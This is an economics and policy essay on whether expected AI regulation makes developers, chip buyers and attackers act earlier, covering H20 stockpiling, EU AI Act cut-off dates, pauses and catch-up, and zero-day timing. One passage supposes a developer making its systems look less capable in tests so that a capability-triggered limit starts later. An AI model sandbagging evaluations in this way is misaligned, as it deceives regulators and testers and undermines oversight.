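The harm from an early release depends on how the developer saved time. If it only trained the system faster, users get the same system sooner, but if it cut two months of testing, it releases the system knowing less about its faults. An exemption for earlier systems adds to the harm, because they can stay on sale without the safeguards that the rule requires of later ones.

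Bostrom gives a reason to think that losing testing time is especially harmful for very powerful AI. Until such a system exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly. In his model, safety improves very fast for the first weeks or months after that, fairly fast for about another year, and then more slowly. He therefore recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. On his view, a rush that sped up only training could do little harm or even some good, but a rush that cut testing would remove the months when safety improves fastest.

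Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the risk added by losing time for safety research, whatever the cause. If all three developers' systems reach their most dangerous stage a month earlier, less of that research has been done by then, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 77 per cent. In a version where the probability starts at 25 per cent, a month adds just over one percentage point. A rush that saved a month would therefore do some harm in this model, but much less than the competition that already speeds developers up.

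Outside testers could also struggle if many companies released systems at once. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) comments on a proposed American framework under which a government body would evaluate frontier systems before release. The body could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Suppose the testers can evaluate two systems a month and each evaluation is due within a month. If six systems arrive together, as they might before a ban or a cut-off date in another law, four will reach the deadline without a full evaluation.

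A voluntary arrangement gives even less protection against a rush, because a developer in a hurry can decline it. R&D World describes American support for a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier systems before release. A developer three weeks from a cut-off date would have a strong reason to refuse, since the review would run past that date.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, cautions that nothing guarantees they will. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they spend on building their systems and on checking them. Outsiders could then see whether checking time fell as a rule approached.

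### Waiting periods, short notice and capability limits

Qi's waiting period is always in force, so developers cannot rush to release before it starts. In the model, two developers improve their systems over time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. After declaring its system finished, each must wait a fixed period before releasing it and cannot improve it during the wait. Qi concludes that both will finish earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release worse systems on the same date as they would have without it.

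This conclusion does not follow from the payoffs in the paper. If a developer finishes at time *a*, waits for a period *d* and discounts the future at rate *r*, it earns

e^(−*r*(*a* + *d*)) × (value of the system at time *a*) × (market share).

The wait multiplies this amount by e^(−*rd*), regardless of when the developer finishes or what its rival does. All payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so the best time to finish stays the same. In Qi's numerical example, developers finish at time 0.38 when there is no rule. With a wait of 0.19, Qi has them finish at 0.19. But the stated payoffs imply that they still finish at 0.38 and release at 0.57, so their systems come out later than without the rule but are just as good.

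A required wait before release can shorten development when developers also face a fixed deadline. If an exemption covers systems released by the end of December and each system needs a two-month review first, developers have to finish by the end of October, so the rush starts earlier.

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could quickly set up rules that make companies slow down, leaving them little time to rush. Its simplest option is a temporary pause. Another would require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making systems more capable. If such a rule were announced long in advance, developers would have good reason to do as much training as possible before it took effect, just as crews fished as much as they could before Kiribati's closure. The group comes closest to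 discussing this incentive in its warning about early data generation.

It also recommends trying out milder limits immediately, such as a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent of compute for safety research. A trial signals to companies that stricter rules may follow. But if it restricts how they use their compute, it also reduces how much they can rush, much as a limit on fishing during the lag would have.

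The group is confident that strict limits should start at roughly the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. In August 2026, its members' median estimates of when this will happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. A developer can't get ahead of a limit that starts at a level of capability, because faster progress also brings the limit forward. It could try to make its systems look less capable in tests, although the group thinks testers could probably detect this. Competition may also weaken the incentive to hold back. If one company's progress triggers the limit for everyone, its rivals can't delay it by slowing down, just as a single fuel owner can't postpone a carbon tax by leaving oil in the ground.

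Members of the group disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now. One argument for acting early is that a government waiting for the milestone may change its mind in the meantime. Developers who expect such delays have less reason to rush, but also less reason to prepare.

Some recent American measures gave developers no clear date to rush ahead of. According to Fortune, the restrictions of mid-2026 came with few rules and little transparency. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, although its text suggests that laws might follow. Such measures may still lead developers to expect stricter rules at some unknown time. In the three-rule example, a constant risk of a ban would favour projects that earn their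 money back quickly.

### Catching up after a pause

Developers may also speed up when a pause ends, drawing on what they accumulated while it lasted. This can happen even if nobody expected the pause, whereas developers can rush before a pause only if they know it is coming.

Bostrom warns that chips and research methods may keep improving while a pause stops companies from training more capable systems. When the pause ends, developers could use these improvements all at once, and progress might be faster and more dangerous than if it had continued steadily. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries about it most for long international agreements. For those, it proposes that countries be able to destroy one another's compute. It considers this less important for a pause in one country, which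 could last only about a year before rivals caught up.

A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how growth in compute leads to catching up. Total compute again doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year at the start of the 18-month period returns with four times as much. If it puts half of that into research, it works twice as fast as it would have done a year earlier. The time *T* that it needs to finish is given by

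2 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1,

so *T* is about 11 months. The developer finishes about 23 months after the pause began instead of 18, which means that a twelve-month pause delays the end by only about five months.

A limit on research after the pause would prevent this. Gan calculates that the developer could follow its original schedule, exactly one year late, by using one-eighth of its compute for research instead of one-half. It could then use the freed three-eighths for safety research. On these assumptions, a pause achieves more if the government restricts research compute for some time after the pause ends.

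The calculation assumes that developers keep adding chips at the same rate during the pause. They might buy fewer if they could not use them for research. But the AI Futures Project's version of a pause lets them use all their compute to serve customers, so they would still earn money from new chips.

A rush and a catch-up can also reinforce each other, since a company might stockpile chips and training data before a pause to use afterwards. Comparing expected pauses with unexpected ones would help researchers distinguish rushing from catching up, because developers can catch up after either kind of pause but have a reason to rush beforehand only if they expect it.

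## What AI companies did when restrictions were expected

Chinese technology companies hurried to buy AI chips in early 2025, partly because they expected the United States to restrict them. There is much less evidence that developers have trained or released models sooner because they expected a rule. A company can buy chips early but use them when it had originally planned to, or use them only to serve existing customers, so a rush to buy chips does not show that anyone built more capable AI sooner.

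### Orders for the H20 chip

The first US restrictions, in 2022, stopped the American chip designer Nvidia from selling its better chips in China, so it offered buyers there the H800, a slower version of its H100. When the US tightened the rules, Nvidia made the H20 for China to replace the H800. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the H20 has about a tenth of the H100's power for training models and a fifth of its power for running them.

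The three Chinese companies had seen Washington tighten the rules before, so in 2024 they began preparing for limits on the H20 too. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025 if possible. One of Nikkei Asia's sources valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion and said several billion dollars' worth arrived in time. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The two figures probably cover many of the same orders.

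On 9 April, about seven weeks before the buyers' target date, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia (2025) reported how many it had sold by then, and *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) gives analysts' estimate for the year before.

| H20 orders and sales | Value |
|---|---|
| Estimated sales in 2024 | About $12 billion |
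| Orders from January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion |
| Sales from 27 January 2025 until the licence rule | $4.6 billion |
| Further sales that Nvidia could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion |

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten and a half weeks, or $0.44 billion a week. Its 2024 average was $0.23 billion a week. The H20 came out during the first half of that year, and if all the sales fell in the last nine months, the average was $0.31 billion. Nvidia therefore delivered H20s 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before. That increase is much smaller than one would expect from the orders, since in one quarter Chinese companies ordered H20s worth almost as much as everything Nvidia had sold in China over the previous twelve months.

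Orders are a poor measure of a rush when a product is scarce, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (Reuters, October 2026) described orders for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a less powerful product that US rules still allow. One source said Nvidia had warned partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. Reuters links these orders to restrictions already in force, not to a new one, so they are better evidence of companies switching to a permitted chip than of a rush to buy before a new restriction.

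### DeepSeek or the expected restriction

DeepSeek also increased demand for the H20. In January 2025, the Chinese developer released R1, a capable model that was cheap to run, and companies across China began to adopt it. Tencent started building DeepSeek's technology into WeChat in February. Nolan, citing Reuters, reports that sources attributed the surge in H20 orders mainly to DeepSeek rather than to fear of regulation. OODA Loop, summarising the same Reuters report, says the threat of further controls could also have been a factor.

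Purchases by smaller companies support the DeepSeek explanation. Healthcare and education businesses were buying servers with H20 chips and DeepSeek models, whereas previously only rich financial and telecoms companies had bought AI servers. It seems more likely that these new buyers wanted to use the new models than that they were all trying to buy before an American export rule took effect.

The largest buyers, however, had begun to prepare before R1 came out, and they wanted a year's supply within a few months. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that every major company had stockpiled H20s because the industry widely expected the restriction. The executive also said that the chip performed strongly and was still legal to buy.

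The two explanations are compatible. DeepSeek's success can explain why companies wanted more chips, and the expected restriction can explain why the largest companies wanted them so quickly. Sales figures alone cannot show how much each contributed, because both raised orders in the same months, before the licence rule cut off supply.

A report about ByteDance's stockpile is less reliable. Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* relays a claim by the Chinese business outlet Caijing that ByteDance had accumulated chips worth $13.7 billion and sold some to its rivals. ByteDance denied the claim. If all of these chips were H20s, ByteDance would have bought about four-fifths of the H20s Nvidia had sold by then, which is hard to reconcile with large purchases by Tencent and Alibaba. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*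 describes a notice bearing the name of the server maker H3C that warned of uncertain H20 supplies, but H3C said it had never issued the notice.

The expected restriction may have done little to speed up the training of new models, even if it caused much of the buying. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that the H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, and that many large models still relied on older H100s and H800s for training. The early purchases may have mattered more after the restriction began. A supplier who met ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business then found them calm, with their plans for new data centres unchanged.

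Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use.

### Beijing's limit on H200 orders

Late in 2025, President Trump reversed an earlier ban and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The main uncertainty became what China would allow. In January 2026, Beijing reportedly asked some technology companies to stop ordering H200s while it decided. According to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, which cites The Information, one aim was to keep companies from stockpiling American chips before the decision.

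Beijing tried to limit purchases during the lag, as Kiribati could have limited fishing before its closure. The request suggests that officials expected an early rush, as they had reason to after the previous year's H20 orders. We can't tell from the request how many chips companies would otherwise have bought.

The limit on imports largely held. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Officials had reportedly indicated in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Some chips also reached the mainland through intermediaries. The price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

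The chips in Hong Kong are weak evidence of a rush to beat a ban, because whoever paid for them may have expected Beijing to relent.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing time in overseas data centres. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such remote access, but the Senate did not take it up. The department was also preparing its own rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

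In early November, a political scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made tighter controls seem more likely. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report of 12 November carried by AsiaOne, found that some Chinese companies had asked overseas data centres about reserving capacity. A large cloud provider and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. Traders in China's unofficial chip market had started stockpiling because they feared a crackdown on smuggling.

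This is the clearest recent case of companies trying to act before an expected restriction, but they had little time. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, announced its rule in a statement dated 15 November (BIS 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, a week after the Reuters report. Companies that asked about capacity may also not have used it, and Reuters does not say how many signed contracts.

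The rule offered little reward for reserving capacity early. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. If the data centre did not obtain one, a company that had reserved capacity on 12 November could count on it only until 17 February 2027, about 14 weeks later. A separate 30-day clause covers some shipments already on their way.

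Nvidia appears to have moved in the opposite direction before the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. If Nvidia did this because it expected the rule, the change resembles the divestment effect. But it may have been responding to questions it faced about chips that had already reached Chinese users.

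Many data centre operators seem not to have prepared. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule took effect, sellers offered thousands of B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. The chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Rental prices dipped, and operators in Asia looked for American customers. The press had reported that the rule was coming, but these operators either had not expected it so soon or had not believed it would affect them.

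### The European Union's cut-off date for models

The EU's AI Act allows a more direct test of whether developers hurry to release models, because it came into force in August 2024 with a cut-off date set a year later. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document how the models work, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For models that were on the market before the cut-off, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

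Two extra years are worth almost as much as a permanent exemption if the developer will replace the model within that time. A developer with a release due in August 2025 should therefore have tried to bring it forward to July. The table lists notable language models released within eight weeks of the date, excluding small models and minor updates.

| 7 June to 1 August 2025 | 2 August to 26 September 2025 |
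|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-pro (10 June) | OpenAI gpt-oss (5 August) |
| Mistral Magistral (10 June) | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August) |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, stable versions (17 June) | OpenAI GPT-5 (7 August) |
| xAI Grok 4 (9 July) | Mistral Medium 3.1 (12 August) |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 (11 July) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (21 August) |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Coder (22 July) | xAI Grok 4 Fast (19 September) |
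| Z.ai GLM-4.5 (28 July) | Alibaba Qwen3-Max (24 September) |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | |

Eight releases came before the date and seven after it, so the count shows no sign of a rush. With only 15 releases, though, a small rush could easily go undetected. If each release were equally likely to fall on either side of the date, ten or more would come before it about 15 per cent of the time. The count also depends on where the window ends and which releases count as notable. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, three days too late for the table. Releases tend to cluster, too, because developers respond to one another.

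The dates of individual releases are more informative. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, five days after the cut-off. By the formula in the three-rule example, releasing a model five days earlier costs less than $1 million and saves $400 million. OpenAI's real costs are unknown, and it may have had technical reasons for the date. Still, a company that valued the exemption highly would probably have tried to release the model before the cut-off.

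Google released Deep Think one day before the cut-off, but the timing is weak evidence of a rush. Google had presented it in May, and it is a way of running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market.

The exemption may have been worth little. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so a model released in August 2025 faced a year of obligations without penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had also agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to meet the new obligations. They would have had to do much of the work for their next models anyway.

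Developers may also have been able to keep the exemption while improving their models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same large initial training run as part of the same model. An update such as Claude Opus 4.1 might therefore count as a model already on the market, so its developer could release it after the cut-off without losing the exemption. This makes counting releases less informative, because outsiders often do not know which versions share a training run.

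A better test would compare planned release dates with actual ones, or check whether developers shortened their safety testing in July 2025. Either would require internal records that companies do not publish.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral and the aircraft maker Airbus, asked the European Commission to postpone important parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission kept the August date for the rules on general-purpose models, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems.

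### A later date for high-risk systems

The Act treats AI as high-risk if, for example, employers use it to choose staff or banks use it to judge borrowers. Developers of these systems have a stronger reason to release early than developers of general-purpose models, because a high-risk system already in use when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

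The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The cut-off for the exemption also moved.

A slower rival could therefore still obtain the same exemption as a company that hurried to release a recruitment system before August 2026. The delay also gives companies 16 more months to release exempt systems, much like the second untaxed period in Jus and Meier's model, though companies may now doubt the new date too. There is no published study of whether companies released high-risk systems early because of either date.

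### Proposed bans in the United States

In late 2026, American AI developers faced the prospect of much stricter rules. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a government department to police the industry. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. Democrats won control of both houses that month and take over in January 2027.

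There is no documented case of a developer or investor speeding up or slowing down because of these proposals. The training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 came before the bill and followed security incidents.

There is also no documented case of a company lobbying specifically because of the proposed bans, although AI companies were lobbying on AI law more generally. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had been circulating its own AI safety bill in Congress. Anthropic could have had many reasons, including wanting one national set of rules. The heads of several technology companies had publicly asked for regulation before the Sanders bill appeared, while Congress and President Trump showed little urgency (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

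The lack of a visible response is unsurprising. The bill had not passed either house, and even under the new Congress it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In the three-rule example, if the rule has a 5 per cent chance of starting on time, developers have reason to hurry only releases due within about four weeks after the start date. Developers also cannot aim for a particular month until a bill has a realistic start date.

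Like a limit on research compute, a ban on using AI to build better AI would give developers a reason to do as much of that work as possible before the ban took effect. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the work happens inside companies and need not lead to an early release. They would have to look at how companies divide their computing power between research and customers, which few companies disclose in detail.

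If the new Congress takes up such a bill, researchers could use Norman and Schlenker's method to compare changes in its odds of passing with changes in chip rental prices. If rents rose when a ban became more likely, that would suggest that developers want more compute before it starts, while a fall would suggest that they expect to need less. Rents also respond to export rules and new data centres, so researchers would need enough separate pieces of political news to isolate the bill's effect.

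## Whether expected defences prompt earlier attacks or releases

Fuel owners who expect a cheaper clean substitute have a reason to sell sooner. The same reasoning applies to anyone who is holding something back because they expect it to be worth more later, and then learns that a coming change will make it worth less.

An attacker who knows of a software flaw that its makers have not found may have a reason to use it before it is repaired. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the makers have had no days to repair it. Some governments keep stocks of zero-days, which lose value whenever defenders find and repair one of the flaws. In 2026, AI systems began to find flaws much faster than people had, which gave holders of zero-days a reason to expect more repairs.

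### When to use a flaw and when to keep it

Suppose a flaw is worth 100 to its holder now and 120 in a year, and that using it once reveals it. If *p* is the chance that it is still unrepaired after a year, waiting is worth 120*p*. Waiting is better than using it now only if *p* is above 100/120, or about 83 per cent.

| Chance that the flaw survives the year | Value of waiting | Better for the holder |
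|---|---|---|
| 98% | 117.6 | Wait |
| 90% | 108 | Wait |
| 83.3% | 100 | No difference |
| 80% | 96 | Use now |
| 60% | 72 | Use now |

If defenders acquire a tool that raises the yearly chance of a repair from 10 to 20 per cent, the holder stops waiting and uses the flaw. The chance of a repair plays the same role as the chance of expropriation in Sinn's formula. But the tool changes the decision only for holders near the break-even point. If the chance of a repair rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the holder still waits. If it was already 20 per cent before the tool arrived, the holder would have used the flaw anyway.

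Some attacks go unnoticed, so the holder may be able to use the flaw again. If the chance of a second use next year is 50 per cent, using the flaw now is worth 100 + 0.5 × 120 = 160, while waiting is worth at most 120. Waiting is better only if using the flaw now lowers its chance of surviving until next year by more than 83 percentage points.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) builds a fuller model around these two chances. In the model, a flaw's persistence is the chance that it survives a year unused, and its stealth is the chance that it survives being used. The gain available to the holder varies each year from 1 to 6, like the roll of a die. The holder discounts next year's gains by 10 per cent and decides how large a gain must be to justify using the flaw. If stealth is half of persistence, the best policy is as follows.

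| Persistence | Smallest gain worth using the flaw for | Chance of use in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 3 | 67% |
| 70% | 2 | 83% |
| 40% | 1 | 100% |

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the sooner holders will use the ones they have. This is the logic of the green paradox. Judging by the table, the effect can be moderate, since a fall in persistence from 90 to 70 per cent raises the chance of use in the first year by 17 percentage points.

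Defences that detect attacks have the opposite effect from defences that find flaws. They make holders more patient, because holders become more likely to lose a flaw by using it. If persistence stays at 80 per cent and stealth falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the smallest gain worth acting on rises from 1 to 3.

Criminals who sell stolen card numbers can expect to earn about as much this year as next, so in the model they use a flaw as soon as they have it and for as long as it works. Expecting a repair cannot make them attack sooner, just as owners of low-cost oil who already sell as fast as they can cannot speed up. The argument that expected defences prompt earlier attacks therefore applies mainly to states that are saving flaws for a rare crisis.

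The model is hard to check against real attacks. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four zero-days. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 66 per cent, and Axelrod and Iliev think this fragility pushed the attackers to act soon. They suggest that Chinese spies who acted when tension was low expected either low persistence or high stealth. Outsiders can observe neither, so the model can explain almost any timing after the event. *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson and Griffin, proposes an alternative with fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

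### Attacks after AI began to find flaws

A zero-day used to be fairly safe from discovery. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on two web browsers in which people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of several hundred flaws over three years.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) finds that these organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology companies, which could not use the model. The American organisations repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

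Anyone saving a flaw in these organisations' software now had good reason to use it. If many did, the number of flaws already under attack when the organisations disclosed them should have risen. Mosk finds no clear change in that number, which was about four a month.

Mosk was looking for the opposite effect, a fall in attacks as defenders found flaws first. He expects any fall to come late, because attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the project began. But a hurried attacker would have used those same flaws in these months, so the period is better for testing whether attackers rushed than whether repairs reduced attacks.

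The test is still weak. Chinese companies would be the best comparison group, since nobody expected them to get the model, but attackers used too few of their flaws to give a reliable result. Mosk instead uses 26 other large companies, and covers only flaws disclosed up to May 2026. The results rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The comparison would also miss a rush against all companies at once, which we would expect if attackers thought AI-assisted repair would soon spread.

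Public records omit some attacks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that attackers use some zero-days quietly and that companies fix others without a full public account. It adds that stolen passwords are often a cheaper way in, and that many attackers therefore have no stock of flaws to protect.

AI also helps attackers replace the flaws they use. According to a Fortune report in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google stopped hackers who had used AI to find a zero-day and planned to exploit it on a large scale. If new flaws are easy to find, attackers lose less by using one they already have. This gives them another reason to attack sooner, but it comes from better tools rather than from an expected defence.

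### Attacks that follow news of a repair

Attackers also hurry once they learn that a fix exists or is coming. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the investment firm a16z, describes an operator whose AI agents attacked a print-management program four days after two flaws in it were disclosed. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. In another case, details of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP leaked, and Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out.

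These attacks only resemble the green paradox. As far as anyone knows, the attackers had not been saving the flaws. The attackers learned of the flaws from the disclosure or the leak, and then had limited time before users installed the repair. They might have attacked just as quickly if no repair had been coming.

Even vague news of a coming repair may be enough for attackers to find the flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its repair was public, though he knew only roughly what it concerned. An early announcement can therefore do harm even if nobody holds a stock of known flaws, because attackers can learn from it where to look. Announcing a carbon tax doesn't help fuel owners in this way, because they already know where their oil is.

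Software makers can avoid both problems by saying nothing until a fix is ready. This is harder for open-source developers, who often work in public. Even if the makers keep the secret, users need time to install the fix, and attackers can use that time.

### Encrypted data collected for later

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that today's computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a powerful quantum computer could. A spy agency can store messages that it cannot read now and decrypt them when it has such a machine. Quantum-resistant encryption, which relies on different problems, protects whatever people send after they switch to it, but not data that someone has already copied.

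On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. It said AI companies had told the government of discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use (NSA, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple and Google, called for a switch "as soon as possible", and British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery (statements collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

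The NSA also states that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. It names no country, target or date, so this is an official assertion, not a documented case. There is a documented precedent in the Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers collected during the Second World War and read in the late 1940s. But there is no public evidence that anyone is collecting data faster because of the planned switch. If adversaries were already collecting all they could, the switch may not have affected how much they collect.

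In theory, a planned switch can prompt earlier collection only of data that will be sent again. A message sent once must be copied when it is sent, and protecting next year's messages does not make it more worth taking. But suppose a company sends a copy of its customer records between two offices every month, and the copies get fuller over time. A collector with limited storage might prefer to wait for a later copy. Because the switch will make later copies unreadable, the collector has a reason to take one now, by the same logic as the green paradox.

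The switch can also discourage collection. Suppose gaining access to a communications link costs 100 and yields data worth 30 a year. With five years left before the switch, the collector would gain 50, but with three years left it would lose 10, so it would not seek access. This is the divestment effect again, and it may matter most for access that is expensive to set up. Collectors who already have access will keep using it, much as oil companies keep existing wells running.

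An earlier deadline leaves less time for a rush. Otto reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, which cuts the remaining time from about nine years to about four. Collectors would have to work more than twice as fast to gather as much readable data before the new deadline as they would have before the old one. Even a large rush would therefore probably leave them with less data, if agencies meet the new deadline. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's list of steps begins with an inventory of the encryption in use, so the switch will take time even where work starts immediately.

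The December warnings may also have made stored data more valuable. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, infers from the NSA's wording that the new discovery does not need a quantum computer. If so, some stored data could become readable years earlier than collectors had expected, which gives them another reason to collect now. This reason is unrelated to the green paradox, in which owners hurry because they expect lower prices.

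The undisclosed discovery fits the paradox better. If a hostile government had found the same weakness and was saving it, that government would have learned from the warnings that the weakness would lose its value as organisations switched. Because the AI companies and governments kept the details secret, the warnings were less useful to attackers who did not already know of the weakness. At least a few owners of valuable data acted quickly. Within hours, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, into newer, more secure formats, though the timing could be a coincidence.

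### Developers who expect better safety methods

Whether expecting better safety methods would make a frontier developer release a system sooner depends on how those methods would change the value of waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system would earn 100 if released now or 90 if released in a year, and would do expected harm of 30 either way. A developer that pays for all the harm would net 70 by releasing now or 60 by waiting, so it releases now. If a new method will cut the expected harm to 10 within the year, waiting is worth 80, so the developer waits.

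A developer that pays for only a third of the harm gets 90 by releasing now or about 87 by releasing later, so it releases now, as it would have without the new method. In both cases the method makes waiting more attractive, whereas a clean substitute makes waiting less attractive to fuel owners.

The method can hasten a release if it also helps rivals. Suppose a developer's system would earn 130 after another year of improvements. With harm of 30, the developer gets 100 by waiting and 70 by releasing now, so it waits. Now suppose the new method would allow more cautious companies to enter the market next year, cutting the developer's earnings from waiting to 75. Even with the harm reduced to 10, waiting is then worth only 65, less than the 70 from releasing now, so the developer releases now. This case does follow the logic of the green paradox, because an expected improvement lowers the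 value of waiting.

No published study has examined whether developers behave this way. The clearest evidence is of a developer waiting. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, and Fortune reported that the company was worried about misuse. Anthropic gave selected organisations time to repair their software first, and in June it extended access to about 150 more. Bostrom's proposal to pause briefly before full deployment also supports waiting.

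Anthropic was waiting for other companies to make repairs, though, not for a better way to make the model itself safe. The model also helped produce those repairs, so keeping it entirely private would have delayed them. Mosk also notes that the defenders' advantage depends on attackers not having a comparable model. A developer that expects a rival to release one soon has less to gain by holding its own back.
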